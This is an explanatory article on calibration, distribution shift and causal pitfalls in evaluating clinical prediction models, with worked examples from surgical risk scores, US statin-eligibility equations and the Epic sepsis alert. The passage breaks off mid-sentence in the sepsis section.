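# Calibration and distribution shift in evaluating learned systems that recommend actions

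## What accuracy leaves out when a system recommends an action

A learned system is a computer program that its developers fit to past records instead of writing its rules by hand. Many such systems only make forecasts, but others inform decisions about people, such as whether a surgeon operates, whether a judge releases a defendant before trial, or which jobseeker gets a place on a training course. Evaluating a system of the second kind means finding out whether people do better when someone acts on its output. Two difficulties recur, calibration and distribution shift. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. Of the people to whom a model assigns a 20 per cent risk, about 20 in 100 should have the outcome. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build the system and the data it receives in use. Most of the evidence on both comes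 from medicine.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out right, and a system can score high on it without helping anyone choose an action. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients about to have surgery, 50 of whom will develop a blood clot unless they get a preventive drug. A program that predicts "no clot" for everybody is 95 per cent accurate, but it identifies none of the 50 patients who need the drug. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers benchmark most deployed decision systems on predictive accuracy, and that some of these systems fail to improve health, schooling or employment even when their accuracy on the training data is good.

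### Three kinds of system

Suppose that the clinic's patients fall into three groups, and that the drug helps the groups unequally.

| Group | Patients | Risk of a clot without the drug | Risk with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 600 | 2% | 1% |
| Middle risk | 300 | 6% | 3% |
| High risk | 100 | 20% | 19% |

A risk model predicts each patient's probability of the outcome but gives no information about the drug. To turn the prediction into advice, the clinic sets a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which it gives the drug. With a threshold of 10 per cent, the 100 high-risk patients get the drug, which prevents one clot among them. A treatment-effect model predicts how much the drug would reduce each patient's risk, which is one percentage point in the low and high groups and three points in the middle group. If the clinic has only 100 doses and gives them to middle-group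 patients, it prevents three clots instead of one. A policy maps what the clinic knows about a patient directly to an action, "drug" or "no drug", and need not output a number.

In Liu and colleagues' notation, Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the action and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Targeting by risk means acting where the expected value of Y(0) is above a threshold. The policy with the best average outcome acts where the expected difference between Y(1) and Y(0) is large enough. If a budget caps the number of people treated, it treats those with the largest expected difference first.

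Risk is often a decent guide in practice, although the clinic's figures were chosen to make it a bad one. *Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) cites comparisons in which risk-based rules were competitive with causal methods, for instance where risk and benefit rise together or where samples are too small to estimate effects well. Liu and colleagues also grant that there is a moral case for helping the neediest first, even if others would gain more. But whether risk and benefit rise together depends on the treatment, and a risk model's good test results are not evidence that they do.

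A risk model gives good advice only if its probabilities are right near the threshold and the action helps the people above it. A treatment-effect model can be wrong about both risks and still advise well if the errors cancel. For example, if it predicts risks of 12 per cent without the drug and 9 per cent with it for a patient whose true risks are 6 and 3 per cent, it still gets the 3-point difference right. A policy only has to pick the better action. Its success is measured by policy value, which is the average outcome if everyone in a stated population got the action that the policy picks. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) measures this value relative to treating no one, so giving the drug to the clinic's middle group has a value of nine clots prevented per 1,000 patients. If a policy outputs no probabilities, the tester cannot check calibration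 and has to estimate policy value directly.

All of this assumes that someone acts on the advice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which researchers randomised caseworkers' access to a tool that used estimated treatment effects to suggest an employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

### Ranking and calibration

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people who have the outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. Random scores get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Suppose the clinic has a risk model that predicts 2, 6 and 20 per cent for its three groups, which are the true risks without the drug. If each of the 50 patients who will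 have a clot is paired with each of the 950 who will not, the clot patient has the higher score in 73 per cent of pairs, counting ties as half, so the AUROC is 0.73.

Doubling every prediction, to 4, 12 and 40 per cent, leaves the order of every pair unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.73. But the middle group is now above the 10 per cent threshold, so the clinic gives the drug to 400 patients instead of 100. (Doubling the predictions has the same effect as halving the threshold, so the size of the increase depends on how many people had original predictions between 5 and 10 per cent.) A 10 per cent threshold suits a clinic that would accept up to nine needless treatments for each treated patient who would otherwise have a clot. Of the 400 patients, 38 would otherwise have a clot and 362 would not, which is more than nine to one, so by its own standard the clinic would do better to give the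 drug to nobody.

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the same point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation. Calibration failed in practice for the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT), a British score for the risk of death within 30 days of an operation. In *National risk prediction model for perioperative mortality in non‐cardiac surgery*, Campbell, Boyle and colleagues (2019) tested SORT on 360,140 New Zealand patients. It ranked them well, with an AUROC of 0.906, but its calibration was so poor that they judged it invalid for that population.

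Poor calibration does not always ruin the advice. Among 894 women on whom researchers later tested ADNEX, there were 23 per cent more malignant tumours than the model predicted. Yet when Van Calster and colleagues weighed true positives against false ones, using the model was still better than operating extensively on everyone or on no one, at every threshold that clinicians thought reasonable. The clinic with the doubled predictions could also correct its advice by moving the threshold to 20 per cent, which selects the original 100 patients. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) treats the general problem. The optimal threshold loses nothing in the limit of large samples if the model is correctly specified, but it may no longer be the best if the model is misspecified. So a threshold that experts derived from the harms and benefits of treatment is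 only as good as the calibration of the model they apply it to, which the AUROC does not measure.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, as when the clinic lends its model to a hospital whose patients are mostly older. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that the mix can also change when the model stays where it is, because the population on which doctors use a device may shift over time. In a prior probability shift, or label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of prevention that makes an infection rarer while the people who do catch it look the same as before. In a concept shift, or concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes.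 For a model of cancer recurrence, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) raises the possibility that two cancer centres with different standards of care see different recurrence rates in patients whose records look alike.

These shifts do different kinds of damage. In a pure label shift at the clinic, clots might become half as common, 25 in 1,000 patients instead of 50, while patients with clots look as they did before and so do patients without them. The AUROC stays at 0.73 because it only compares those two groups with each other. But the correct probabilities fall. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a clot drop by about half for every patient, so someone whose risk used to be 20 per cent now has a risk of about 11 per cent. If nobody updates the model, it overstates every patient's risk roughly twofold. This is the same doubling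 as in the earlier example, but here it happens without any change to the model.

Covariate shift can lower a model's AUROC without harming its calibration. A model whose probabilities are right for every combination of inputs stays calibrated when the mix of cases changes, but patients who are more alike are harder to rank by risk. Semenas, Helleberg and colleagues (2023), in *Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) to predict 30-day postoperative mortality*, tested the British score on 17,965 patients at four Swedish hospitals. The AUROC was 0.91 overall and 0.79 in a subgroup of 1,807 high-risk patients, and they found good calibration in both. Someone who read only the AUROC would conclude that the score had got worse.

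SORT's failure in New Zealand is hard to classify. Semenas and colleagues report that 0.7 per cent of the New Zealand patients died within 30 days, against 1.4 per cent in the original British data, and that 96 per cent were in the two fittest of five grades of physical status, against 77 per cent. They suggest that this milder case mix may help explain why SORT overestimated deaths so badly, but add that it cannot be the whole explanation. It probably doesn't explain most of the overestimate either, because physical status is one of SORT's inputs, so fitter patients already get lower predicted risks. For the score to overestimate deaths across the whole cohort, New Zealanders must have died less often than the formula implies for people with the same recorded inputs. Either the relation between inputs and death differs between the two countries, or the formula already overestimated the risk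 for fit patients, an error that matters more where almost everyone is fit.

A change in how diagnoses are coded may be enough to lower a model's performance. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained models year by year to predict death in hospital, using the records of more than 40,000 patients at one American medical centre from 2008 to 2019. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the switch from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, and the switch coincided with a drop in performance.

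Distribution shift can also affect policies. Mandal points out that most policy learning theory guarantees good results only in the population that generated the training data, and that a policy optimal there may do arbitrarily badly elsewhere. A simple rule, such as treating everyone over 60, may get good average results because of a mix of patients that the next hospital does not have.

### Internal and external validation

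Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as the training data. Developers may set some patients aside for testing, rotate which patients are set aside (cross-validation), or resample the data (the bootstrap). External validation tests the unchanged model on data from another place, time or study. SORT has been tested both ways. In *Development and validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)*, Protopapa, Simpson and colleagues (2014) validated the score internally by building it on one part of a British data set of 19,097 cases and testing it on the other. The New Zealand and Swedish tests were external, and they gave different results. Even the Swedish result was imperfect, since the mean predicted risk was 1.2 per cent and 1.6 per cent of the patients died. A successful external validation is evidence that a model works in the place where it was tested and in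 similar places.

It is also useful to check what kind of validation produced each figure in a comparison. After rejecting SORT, Campbell and colleagues built a replacement, NZRISK, on a random three quarters of the New Zealand data and tested it on the remaining quarter. For death within a month, its AUROC was 0.921. Its calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are spread out by the right amount, was 1.12, compared with 5.32 for SORT and an ideal of 1. This large improvement gave New Zealand surgeons good reason to prefer NZRISK. But its test patients came from the same health system and the same two years as its training data, which made the test much easier than the one SORT had failed.

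### The outcome of the action not taken

Someone can test a forecast of a clot by waiting to see whether the patient has one. Advice about actions cannot be tested this way, because for each person the tester sees only the outcome of the action that was taken. If the clinic gives the drug to its 100 high-risk patients, it will count 19 clots, but it cannot tell from its records that there would have been 20 without the drug. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It affects treatment-effect models and policies directly, and it affects a risk model as soon as anyone uses the risk to choose a treatment.

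Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from people who got the other action, but only under three assumptions, which Liu and colleagues set out. People of every kind must have had some chance of getting each action (overlap). Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of action must have been as good as random (unconfoundedness). Treating one person must also not affect other people's outcomes. Randomising the action ensures unconfoundedness, but in ordinary records it may fail whenever a doctor or judge acted on an unrecorded impression of the person.

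Changing the treatment entry in a risk model does not reliably show how changing the treatment would affect a patient's risk. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PREDICT, a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk. For a certain woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a risk of 11 per cent. If the entry is changed to "no medication", the predicted risk drops to 8 per cent. This does not mean that she should stop taking her tablets. The likely explanation is that doctors prescribe them to people with past episodes of high blood pressure, which raise the risk by themselves and which the model does not include.

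A model fitted only to people who got the treatment, or only to people who did not, has the same problem, and researchers often fit models this way. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of prognostic models for patients on heart-lung bypass machines. All 58 used data only from patients who had received the therapy, although 11 stated that their primary aim was to help decide whether a new patient should start it.

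If developers ignore treatment, the model estimates risk under current care, meaning whatever doctors usually did for such patients. How a clinician should act on that estimate depends on what that care was. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinician whose model predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data had minimal treatment, a very heavy treatment may be worth trying. If those patients had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care is the kinder choice.

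An accurate prediction is most dangerous when people take a low predicted risk as a reason to do less. Van Geloven and colleagues retell the case of a model that predicted death among hospital patients with pneumonia. Its developers hoped to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. The model correctly predicted a low risk for patients with asthma, because hospitals had been giving them effective intensive care. At home, they would probably have fared worse than the model predicted. An ordinary external validation could easily have missed this problem. At another hospital that gave asthma patients the same intensive care, they would again have survived, and the model would have looked well calibrated.

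## Heart-risk equations and who is offered a statin

American doctors use a risk equation to help decide whom to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and with it the chance of a heart attack or stroke. For a patient who has had neither, the doctor enters age, blood pressure, cholesterol and a few other facts. The equation predicts the patient's ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which here means a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the guideline recommends the drug. The pneumonia model went wrong because hospitals had treated the asthma patients in its data. The heart-risk equations may have a milder form of the same problem, since many people in modern heart data take statins.

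### The two sets of equations

The older set, the Pooled Cohort Equations, dates from 2013. Researchers fitted it to five American cohort studies, with separate versions for men and women and for Black and white patients. Each is a Cox regression, which multiplies every risk factor by a coefficient and adds up the results to give a score called the linear predictor, or LP. The ten-year risk is then

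risk = 1 − S₀^exp(LP − average LP)

where S₀ is the share of people with average risk factors who go ten years without an event. If S₀ is 0.95, an average person has a risk of 5 per cent, and someone whose LP is 0.7 above average has a risk of 9.8 per cent.

Doctors came to suspect that these risk estimates were too high for modern patients. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, put the overestimate at 40 to 80 per cent. In 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement, PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events), based on data from more than three million contemporary adults. PREVENT leaves out race and adds kidney function. Its fuller versions also include a measure of how deprived the patient's neighbourhood is. PREVENT is a logistic regression, so the score L is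 the log odds of an event and the risk is e^L / (1 + e^L).

Both sets are risk models, so the threshold has to supply the link between risk and benefit.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be a patient's ten-year risk without a statin, and let r be the proportion by which statins reduce it. MDedge's *Did statin decision making just get harder* puts r at about 20 to 25 per cent at every level of risk. Let h be the harm of ten years of treatment, including side effects, cost and the nuisance of a daily tablet, measured as a fraction of the harm of one heart attack or stroke. Treating the patient prevents rp events on average and costs h. It is worth doing when rp is greater than h, or in other words when

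p > h / r

For over a decade the American threshold for recommending a statin was 7.5 per cent. If r is 25 per cent, that threshold implies an h of 0.01875, so taking the tablets for ten years is about as bad as a 2 per cent chance of a heart attack. It also implies that doctors should treat up to 53 people to prevent one event.

The same trade-off can be written as odds. Among people with a risk of exactly 7.5 per cent, about 12 will stay well for each one who has an event. Treating someone who would have stayed well costs h, and treating someone who would have had an event gains r − h. With the numbers above, the gain is about 12 times the cost, so the two balance. (Net benefit, a measure that weighs true positives against false ones, uses these odds as its weight.)

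Nobody seems to have arrived at 7.5 per cent this way. According to the MDedge column, the American thresholds are arbitrary and a matter of expert opinion, and the US Preventive Services Task Force chose 10 per cent instead. The formula is still useful because it shows that using a threshold means assuming that r and h are about the same for everybody, and that p is the risk the patient would have without the drug.

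### What an overestimate costs

Suppose the equation gives 1,000 people a risk of 7.5 per cent each, but their true risk is 4 per cent, and statins cut events by a quarter.

| Per 1,000 people over ten years | Promised (risk 7.5%) | Delivered (risk 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Events without statins | 75 | 40 |
| Events with statins | 56 | 30 |
| Events prevented | 19 | 10 |
| People treated per event prevented | 53 | 100 |

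The benefit falls by almost half, but the side effects and the cost stay the same. With h at 0.01875, treating 1,000 people does as much harm as about 19 events and prevents 10. By the trade-off between harm and benefit that the threshold implies, they would be better off without the drug.

Underestimating risk also does harm. If the equation predicts a 7 per cent risk for 1,000 people whose true risk is 12 per cent, they fall below the threshold and get no statin. Statins would have prevented 30 events in this group and caused harm equivalent to 19 events.

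### Four levels of calibration

These examples involve a single predicted risk, but an equation gives thousands of different risks and can be right on average while being wrong at the threshold. Statisticians distinguish four levels of calibration, each more demanding than the one before. They assess most of these levels with a calibration plot, which has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical. Perfectly calibrated predictions lie on the diagonal.

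| Level | Condition | On the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | observed rate ÷ average prediction = 1 | The point for the whole group lies on the diagonal |
| Weak | log odds(observed) = a + b × log odds(predicted), with a = 0 and b = 1 | With log-odds axes, the best straight line is the diagonal |
| Moderate | P(event given prediction p) = p, for every p | A smooth curve follows the diagonal all the way along |
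| Strong | P(event given inputs x) = prediction for x, for every x | No single plot can show it |

In the formula for weak calibration, a is the intercept and b is the slope. Analysts usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. An intercept below 0 then means the predictions are too high overall, and one above 0 means they are too low. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out. If the average is right, predictions are then too high for high-risk people and too low for low-risk people, and the plotted line is less steep than the diagonal where they cross. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too bunched together.

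Moderate calibration matters most for a treatment threshold, because it requires that people with a predicted risk of 7.5 per cent have events at that rate. The integrated calibration index is one summary of it, the vertical distance between the smooth calibration curve and the diagonal, averaged over patients. The E50 and E90 are the median and 90th percentile of that distance.

A model can pass this test even if its predictions are wrong for every patient. Suppose it predicts a risk of 6 per cent both for a group of young smokers and for an equally large group of older non-smokers, whose true risks are 8 and 4 per cent. Their combined event rate is 6 per cent, so the curve is on the diagonal. But if the threshold for a statin is 7.5 per cent, the smokers aren't offered one even though their true risk is above it. Strong calibration rules this out, but checking it would require many patients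 with every combination of inputs. In practice, researchers draw separate plots for a few subgroups, such as men and women.

### Recalibration in Kailuan

When an equation ranks people reasonably well but gets their risks wrong, researchers can often correct it without building a new one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*. They tested the Pooled Cohort Equations (the version for white Americans), PREVENT, and a Chinese model called China-PAR on 79,497 adults from the Kailuan community in China, of whom 4,425 had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke within ten years.

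The three models ranked men about equally well, with concordance indices (the counterpart of the AUROC for follow-up data) between 0.675 and 0.685. Their calibration differed much more. Among men, the observed risk was 0.65 times what the old equations predicted and 1.29 times what PREVENT predicted. The old equations' overestimate was 54 per cent of the observed risk. Li and colleagues report it as 34.9 per cent, which is its share of the predicted risk. China-PAR did worst among women, with predictions nearly double the observed risk, so a model built in China was still badly calibrated for this part of the country.

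Li and colleagues then recalibrated each model on 60 per cent of the participants, chosen at random, and tested the results on the other 40 per cent. They used two methods and left the original coefficients in place for both. The simpler method resets the average. For the Cox models this meant replacing S₀ and the average risk factors with local values, and for PREVENT it meant adding a constant to everyone's log odds. The other method, logistic recalibration, also multiplies everyone's score by a constant, which stretches or shrinks the differences between people. For PREVENT the two methods are

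log odds = a + L

log odds = a + b × L

with a and b estimated from local data. The old equations gave these results for men:

| Version | Observed ÷ predicted | Slope | Average distance from the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (whole cohort) | 0.651 | 0.653 | 3.6 points |
| Average reset | 0.977 | 0.655 | 1.5 points |
| Average reset and scores rescaled | 0.997 | 1.005 | 0.3 points |

Resetting the average did not change the slope because it moves everyone's score by the same amount. The slope came from a second Cox model with the original score as its only input. If the old equations predicted four times the event rate for one man as for another, a slope of 0.65 means his actual rate was only about two and a half times as high. Shifting both men's scores equally leaves that ratio unchanged, but multiplying the scores by 0.65 corrects it. Neither method changes the order of the scores,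 so the concordance index was 0.677 with both.

Better calibration improved the advice from only some models. In men, basing treatment on the recalibrated old equations gave a greater net benefit than basing it on the originals. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in net benefit between the original and recalibrated versions of PREVENT.

Like NZRISK in New Zealand, the recalibrated models were tested on people from the same community and years as the data they were fitted to, which made the test easy. Li and colleagues also cite a study of 11,169 rural adults elsewhere in northern China in which the old equations underestimated risk by 76 per cent in men and 88 per cent in women. A version adjusted downwards in Kailuan would do even more harm there, because it would underestimate risk further. The American equations may also have overestimated risk in Kailuan partly because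 they predict other strokes and coronary deaths, whereas Li and colleagues counted only heart attacks and ischaemic strokes.

### A new equation with the old threshold

In the United States, the PREVENT equations were released before anyone had changed the threshold. Wright, McCoy and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, calculated ten-year risk with the old equations and with PREVENT for 50,123 patients who had visited a primary care clinic at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The average risk was 7.5 per cent with the old equations and 3.6 per cent with PREVENT. Of the 36,430 patients who were not taking a statin, 9,541 were above the 7.5 per cent threshold with the old equations and 2,079 with PREVENT, a fall of 78.2 per cent. Only 21 patients gained a recommendation, and they had risk factors such as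 kidney disease that the old equations leave out.

The share of patients who no longer qualified for a statin depended on how close their estimated risk had been to the 7.5 per cent threshold. Patients aged 70 to 75 had the largest drop in average estimated risk, from 18.8 to 8.1 per cent, but many of them stayed above the threshold. Patients in their forties already had low estimated risk, so it could fall only slightly, but 97.8 per cent of those who had qualified no longer did.

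Lowering the threshold to 3 per cent would more than reverse the overall fall in recommendations, giving 27.5 per cent more than the old equations at 7.5 per cent. But a single new threshold cannot restore the same group of patients, because the new equations affect some groups more than others. Recommendations would rise by 32.7 per cent for white patients and fall by 4.7 per cent for Black patients, and they would rise by 53.7 per cent for women but only 5 per cent for men.

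Wright and colleagues had no data on later heart attacks and strokes, so their study cannot show which predictions were right. PREVENT's lower predictions are not right for everyone. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* (Durstenfeld, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2025) compared the equations in 2,853 people with HIV in San Francisco. The median predicted risk was 7.7 per cent with the old equations and 3.3 per cent with PREVENT. Earlier studies had found that even the old equations underestimate risk in people with HIV, so PREVENT probably underestimates it by more.

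### The risk without treatment

The main objection to PREVENT is that its predictions may look accurate only because so many people now take statins. Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues (2025) tested this in *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, using data on 193,885 members of Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a health plan that keeps its own pharmacy records. At the start of the study in 2013, none had cardiovascular disease or diabetes, and none had received a statin in the previous two years. Over the next ten years, 49 per cent filled at least one statin prescription.

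For people whose predicted risk was between 7.5 and 10 per cent, the results were as follows.

| Equations | Average prediction | Observed, everyone | Observed, no statin | Observed, some statin use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREVENT | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 8.7% | 4.5% | 8.3% | 3.0% |

Across everyone, PREVENT's predictions were close to the observed risk, while the old equations predicted nearly twice that risk. Among people who never took a statin, the old equations were close and PREVENT's predictions were much too low. For untreated people in the 5 to 7.5 per cent risk band, PREVENT predicted 6.1 per cent on average, but Lee and colleagues' event counts imply an observed risk of about 9.2 per cent. Their paper prints the observed risk as 8.2 per cent, which is outside its own confidence interval of 8.6 to 9.9.

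The reported calibration slope for PREVENT in untreated people is 1.61, which seems to be calculated in plain percentages. On the log-odds scale, the figures for the lowest and highest risk bands give a slope of only about 1.1. PREVENT's main error in this group was therefore predicting too low a risk throughout, which an analyst could mostly correct by resetting the average predicted risk.

The objection rests on a simple mechanism. If a share f of a group takes statins throughout the ten years, the observed risk is

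p × (1 − r × f)

Suppose that a group's risk without statins is 8 per cent, that half the group takes statins, and that statins reduce risk by a quarter. The observed risk is then 7 per cent, and an equation fitted to this group will predict 7 per cent for similar patients. This forecast is correct if half of them go on to take statins. But a patient deciding whether to start needs to know the risk of not starting, which is 8 per cent. If statins are offered at a threshold of 7.5 per cent, this patient would not be offered one, because statin use among earlier patients lowered the predicted risk.

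PREVENT has an entry for whether the patient takes a statin now, but entering "no" does not solve the problem. It gives the prediction for people who were not taking a statin at the start, and some of them will have started later. In the Kaiser group, where nobody had taken a statin recently, nearly half later started one.

Lee and colleagues are right that deciding whether to start treatment requires the untreated risk, but their 13.5 per cent may not be a good estimate of it. They counted people as treated if they had filled a prescription before their first event. Someone who had a heart attack in the first year had little time to fill one and so usually ended up in the untreated group. Anyone who filled a first prescription in the eighth year must have gone seven years without an event. This sorting would make the treated group look healthier even if statins did nothing.

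The size of the gap suggests it had a large effect. In the PREVENT band above, people who took statins had 55 per cent fewer events than those who did not. That is more than twice the effect MDedge gives for statins. Yet only 11 per cent of the treated people in the study had the drug for more than 80 per cent of the follow-up.

Dividing people by statin use cannot change the total number of events, so the two groups can be recombined to make a rough correction. Suppose, generously, that everyone who ever filled a statin prescription got the full 25 per cent reduction in risk. Their observed risk of 6.1 per cent would have been 8.1 per cent without statins. Judging by the event counts, they make up about 73 per cent of the band, so averaging their corrected risk with that of the untreated people gives 9.6 per cent for the whole band. PREVENT's prediction of 8.6 per cent would then be about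 a tenth too low.

Applying the same correction to the old equations gives an untreated risk of 5.2 per cent, against a prediction of 8.7. The old equations would be right only if statins had prevented about two thirds of events among everyone who had ever filled a prescription. The Kaiser data are therefore a reason to adjust PREVENT upwards a little, but a poor reason to go back to the old equations.

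A better study would count each patient as untreated until their first statin prescription and stop following them at that point. It would also give extra weight to similar patients who remained untreated, because doctors do not choose at random who starts a statin.

The Kailuan results only partly fit this reading. Less than 1 per cent of participants took any lipid-lowering drug at the start, and PREVENT underestimated risk for men, which is consistent with the objection. But it was almost exactly right on average for women, and the old equations still overestimated risk for both sexes.

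### The 2026 guideline

In March 2026 the American cardiology societies adopted PREVENT and lowered the thresholds. The *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026) sets four bands of ten-year risk for adults aged 30 to 79 without cardiovascular disease or very high cholesterol. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton) summarises the advice for each band.

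| Ten-year risk (PREVENT) | Band | Advice on statins |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3% | Low | Improve lifestyle; a statin is reasonable in some cases |
| 3% to below 5% | Borderline | Consider one after discussing other risk factors |
| 5% to below 10% | Intermediate | Start one, of at least moderate intensity |
| 10% or more | High | Start one of high intensity |

The exceptions in the low band are people with fairly high cholesterol and people aged 30 to 59 whose predicted risk over 30 years is at least 10 per cent. The guideline also recommends treatment at ages 40 to 75 for anyone with diabetes, moderate to severe kidney disease or HIV, whatever risk PREVENT predicts. The equation's likely underestimate of risk for people with HIV therefore matters less.

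Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline, gives the reasons for the lower thresholds. For the same patient, PREVENT's estimates are 40 to 50 per cent lower than those from the old equations. A threshold of 3 per cent with PREVENT selects about as many adults for consideration as 5 per cent did with the old equations. In trials among people without cardiovascular disease, the benefits of statins outweighed the harms once the ten-year event rate reached 3 per cent.

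Only trial evidence bears on where the threshold should be. If 7.5 per cent had been the right balance of benefit and harm, it would still be right with a more accurate equation, and the fall in eligibility would mean that doctors had been treating too many people. Keeping the number of eligible people similar would preserve that mistake. The trial evidence suggests, however, that 7.5 per cent was too high from the start. If statins cut events by a quarter, a threshold of 5 per cent means treating up to 80 people to prevent one event, and a threshold of 3 per cent means treating up to 133. Treating that many people is worthwhile only if ten years of statins do very little harm.

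Experts disagree about how widely statins should be prescribed. According to Wright and colleagues, some welcome fewer prescriptions because statins can cause muscle problems and diabetes, while others cite trials and cost-effectiveness studies that support treatment at a risk of 3 per cent. HCPLive (2025) reports an analysis by Khan and colleagues in which people with a risk between 3 and 4.9 per cent had an absolute benefit of less than two percentage points over ten years. Khan and colleagues considered this gain more marginal, but thought that wider eligibility might still prevent the most disease because statins are safe and cost-effective.

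Estimates of how the guideline changes the number of adults recommended a statin range from a decrease of 3 million to an increase of 25 million, mostly because researchers count different things. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) used a national health survey representing 180 million adults. Counting only people who already take a statin or have a firm recommendation, it found a decrease of 3.0 million. Switching to PREVENT at the old threshold would have removed 10.4 million people, but lowering the threshold to 5 per cent restored 7.4 million of them. When the study also counted people for whom the guideline describes a statin only as reasonable, the total rose by 20.8 million. Black adults had the largest decrease on the strict count and the smallest increase on the broad one.

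Spitz and colleagues also used a broad count but found an increase of only 11.2 million, in a sample representing 78 million adults, less than half as many as in Diao and colleagues' study. The eligible share rose from 39.8 to 54.3 per cent, and the same rise in Diao and colleagues' larger population would be about 26 million people. The highest published count, by Sayed, Peterson and Navar, is similar. They found nearly 25 million more eligible adults among those without cardiovascular disease who were not yet taking a lipid-lowering drug, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline*.

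Most of the increase in the broad counts comes from the 30-year criterion. Sayed and colleagues estimate that 16 million adults aged 30 to 59 have a 30-year risk of at least 10 per cent but a ten-year risk below 3 per cent. The calibration of 30-year predictions is much harder to check, because a direct test in 2026 needs people who have been followed since 1996 or earlier, and many of them will have started taking statins during that time.

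## A sepsis alert across different hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids quickly are more likely to survive, but the early signs are vague and doctors miss some cases. Many American hospitals therefore use an automatic alert. The most common one is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a company that sells software for patient records. Every 15 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 based on their record. If the score reaches the hospital's chosen cut-off, staff receive an alert and can examine the patient, order tests or start treatment.

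Researchers can check a sepsis score within days, unlike a 30-year heart prediction, which takes decades. Even so, published AUROCs for the Epic model range from 0.47 to 0.92. Some of this spread comes from differences between hospitals and between the model's two versions. Much of the rest comes from how researchers decided who had sepsis, when it began and which scores to count.

### Version 1 at Michigan

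Version 1, which Epic released in 2018, is a logistic regression, like PREVENT. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83 in Epic's internal documents. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 (7 per cent) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At a cut-off score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18 per cent of hospitalisations but missed 67 per cent of the sepsis cases.

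Alerts occurred in 6,971 hospitalisations, of which 843, or about 12 per cent, involved sepsis. In 660 of the 843, the patient received antibiotics promptly. The alert might have changed the treatment in the other 183, or one in every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

Epic disputed the findings in a reply quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and that a cut-off of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But a higher cut-off would have raised the share of missed cases above 67 per cent, and changing the cut-off could not have improved the AUROC.

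Epic also said that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The Michigan researchers had cited the same 183 patients as evidence of poor performance. Whether finding them justifies nearly 7,000 alerts depends on how much each alert burdens staff.

### Billing codes and clinical criteria

The two sides had also used different labels, which are the recorded outcomes a model is supposed to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objects that hospitals bill for sepsis inconsistently, and argues that Epic in effect trained its model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time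 they recognised it.

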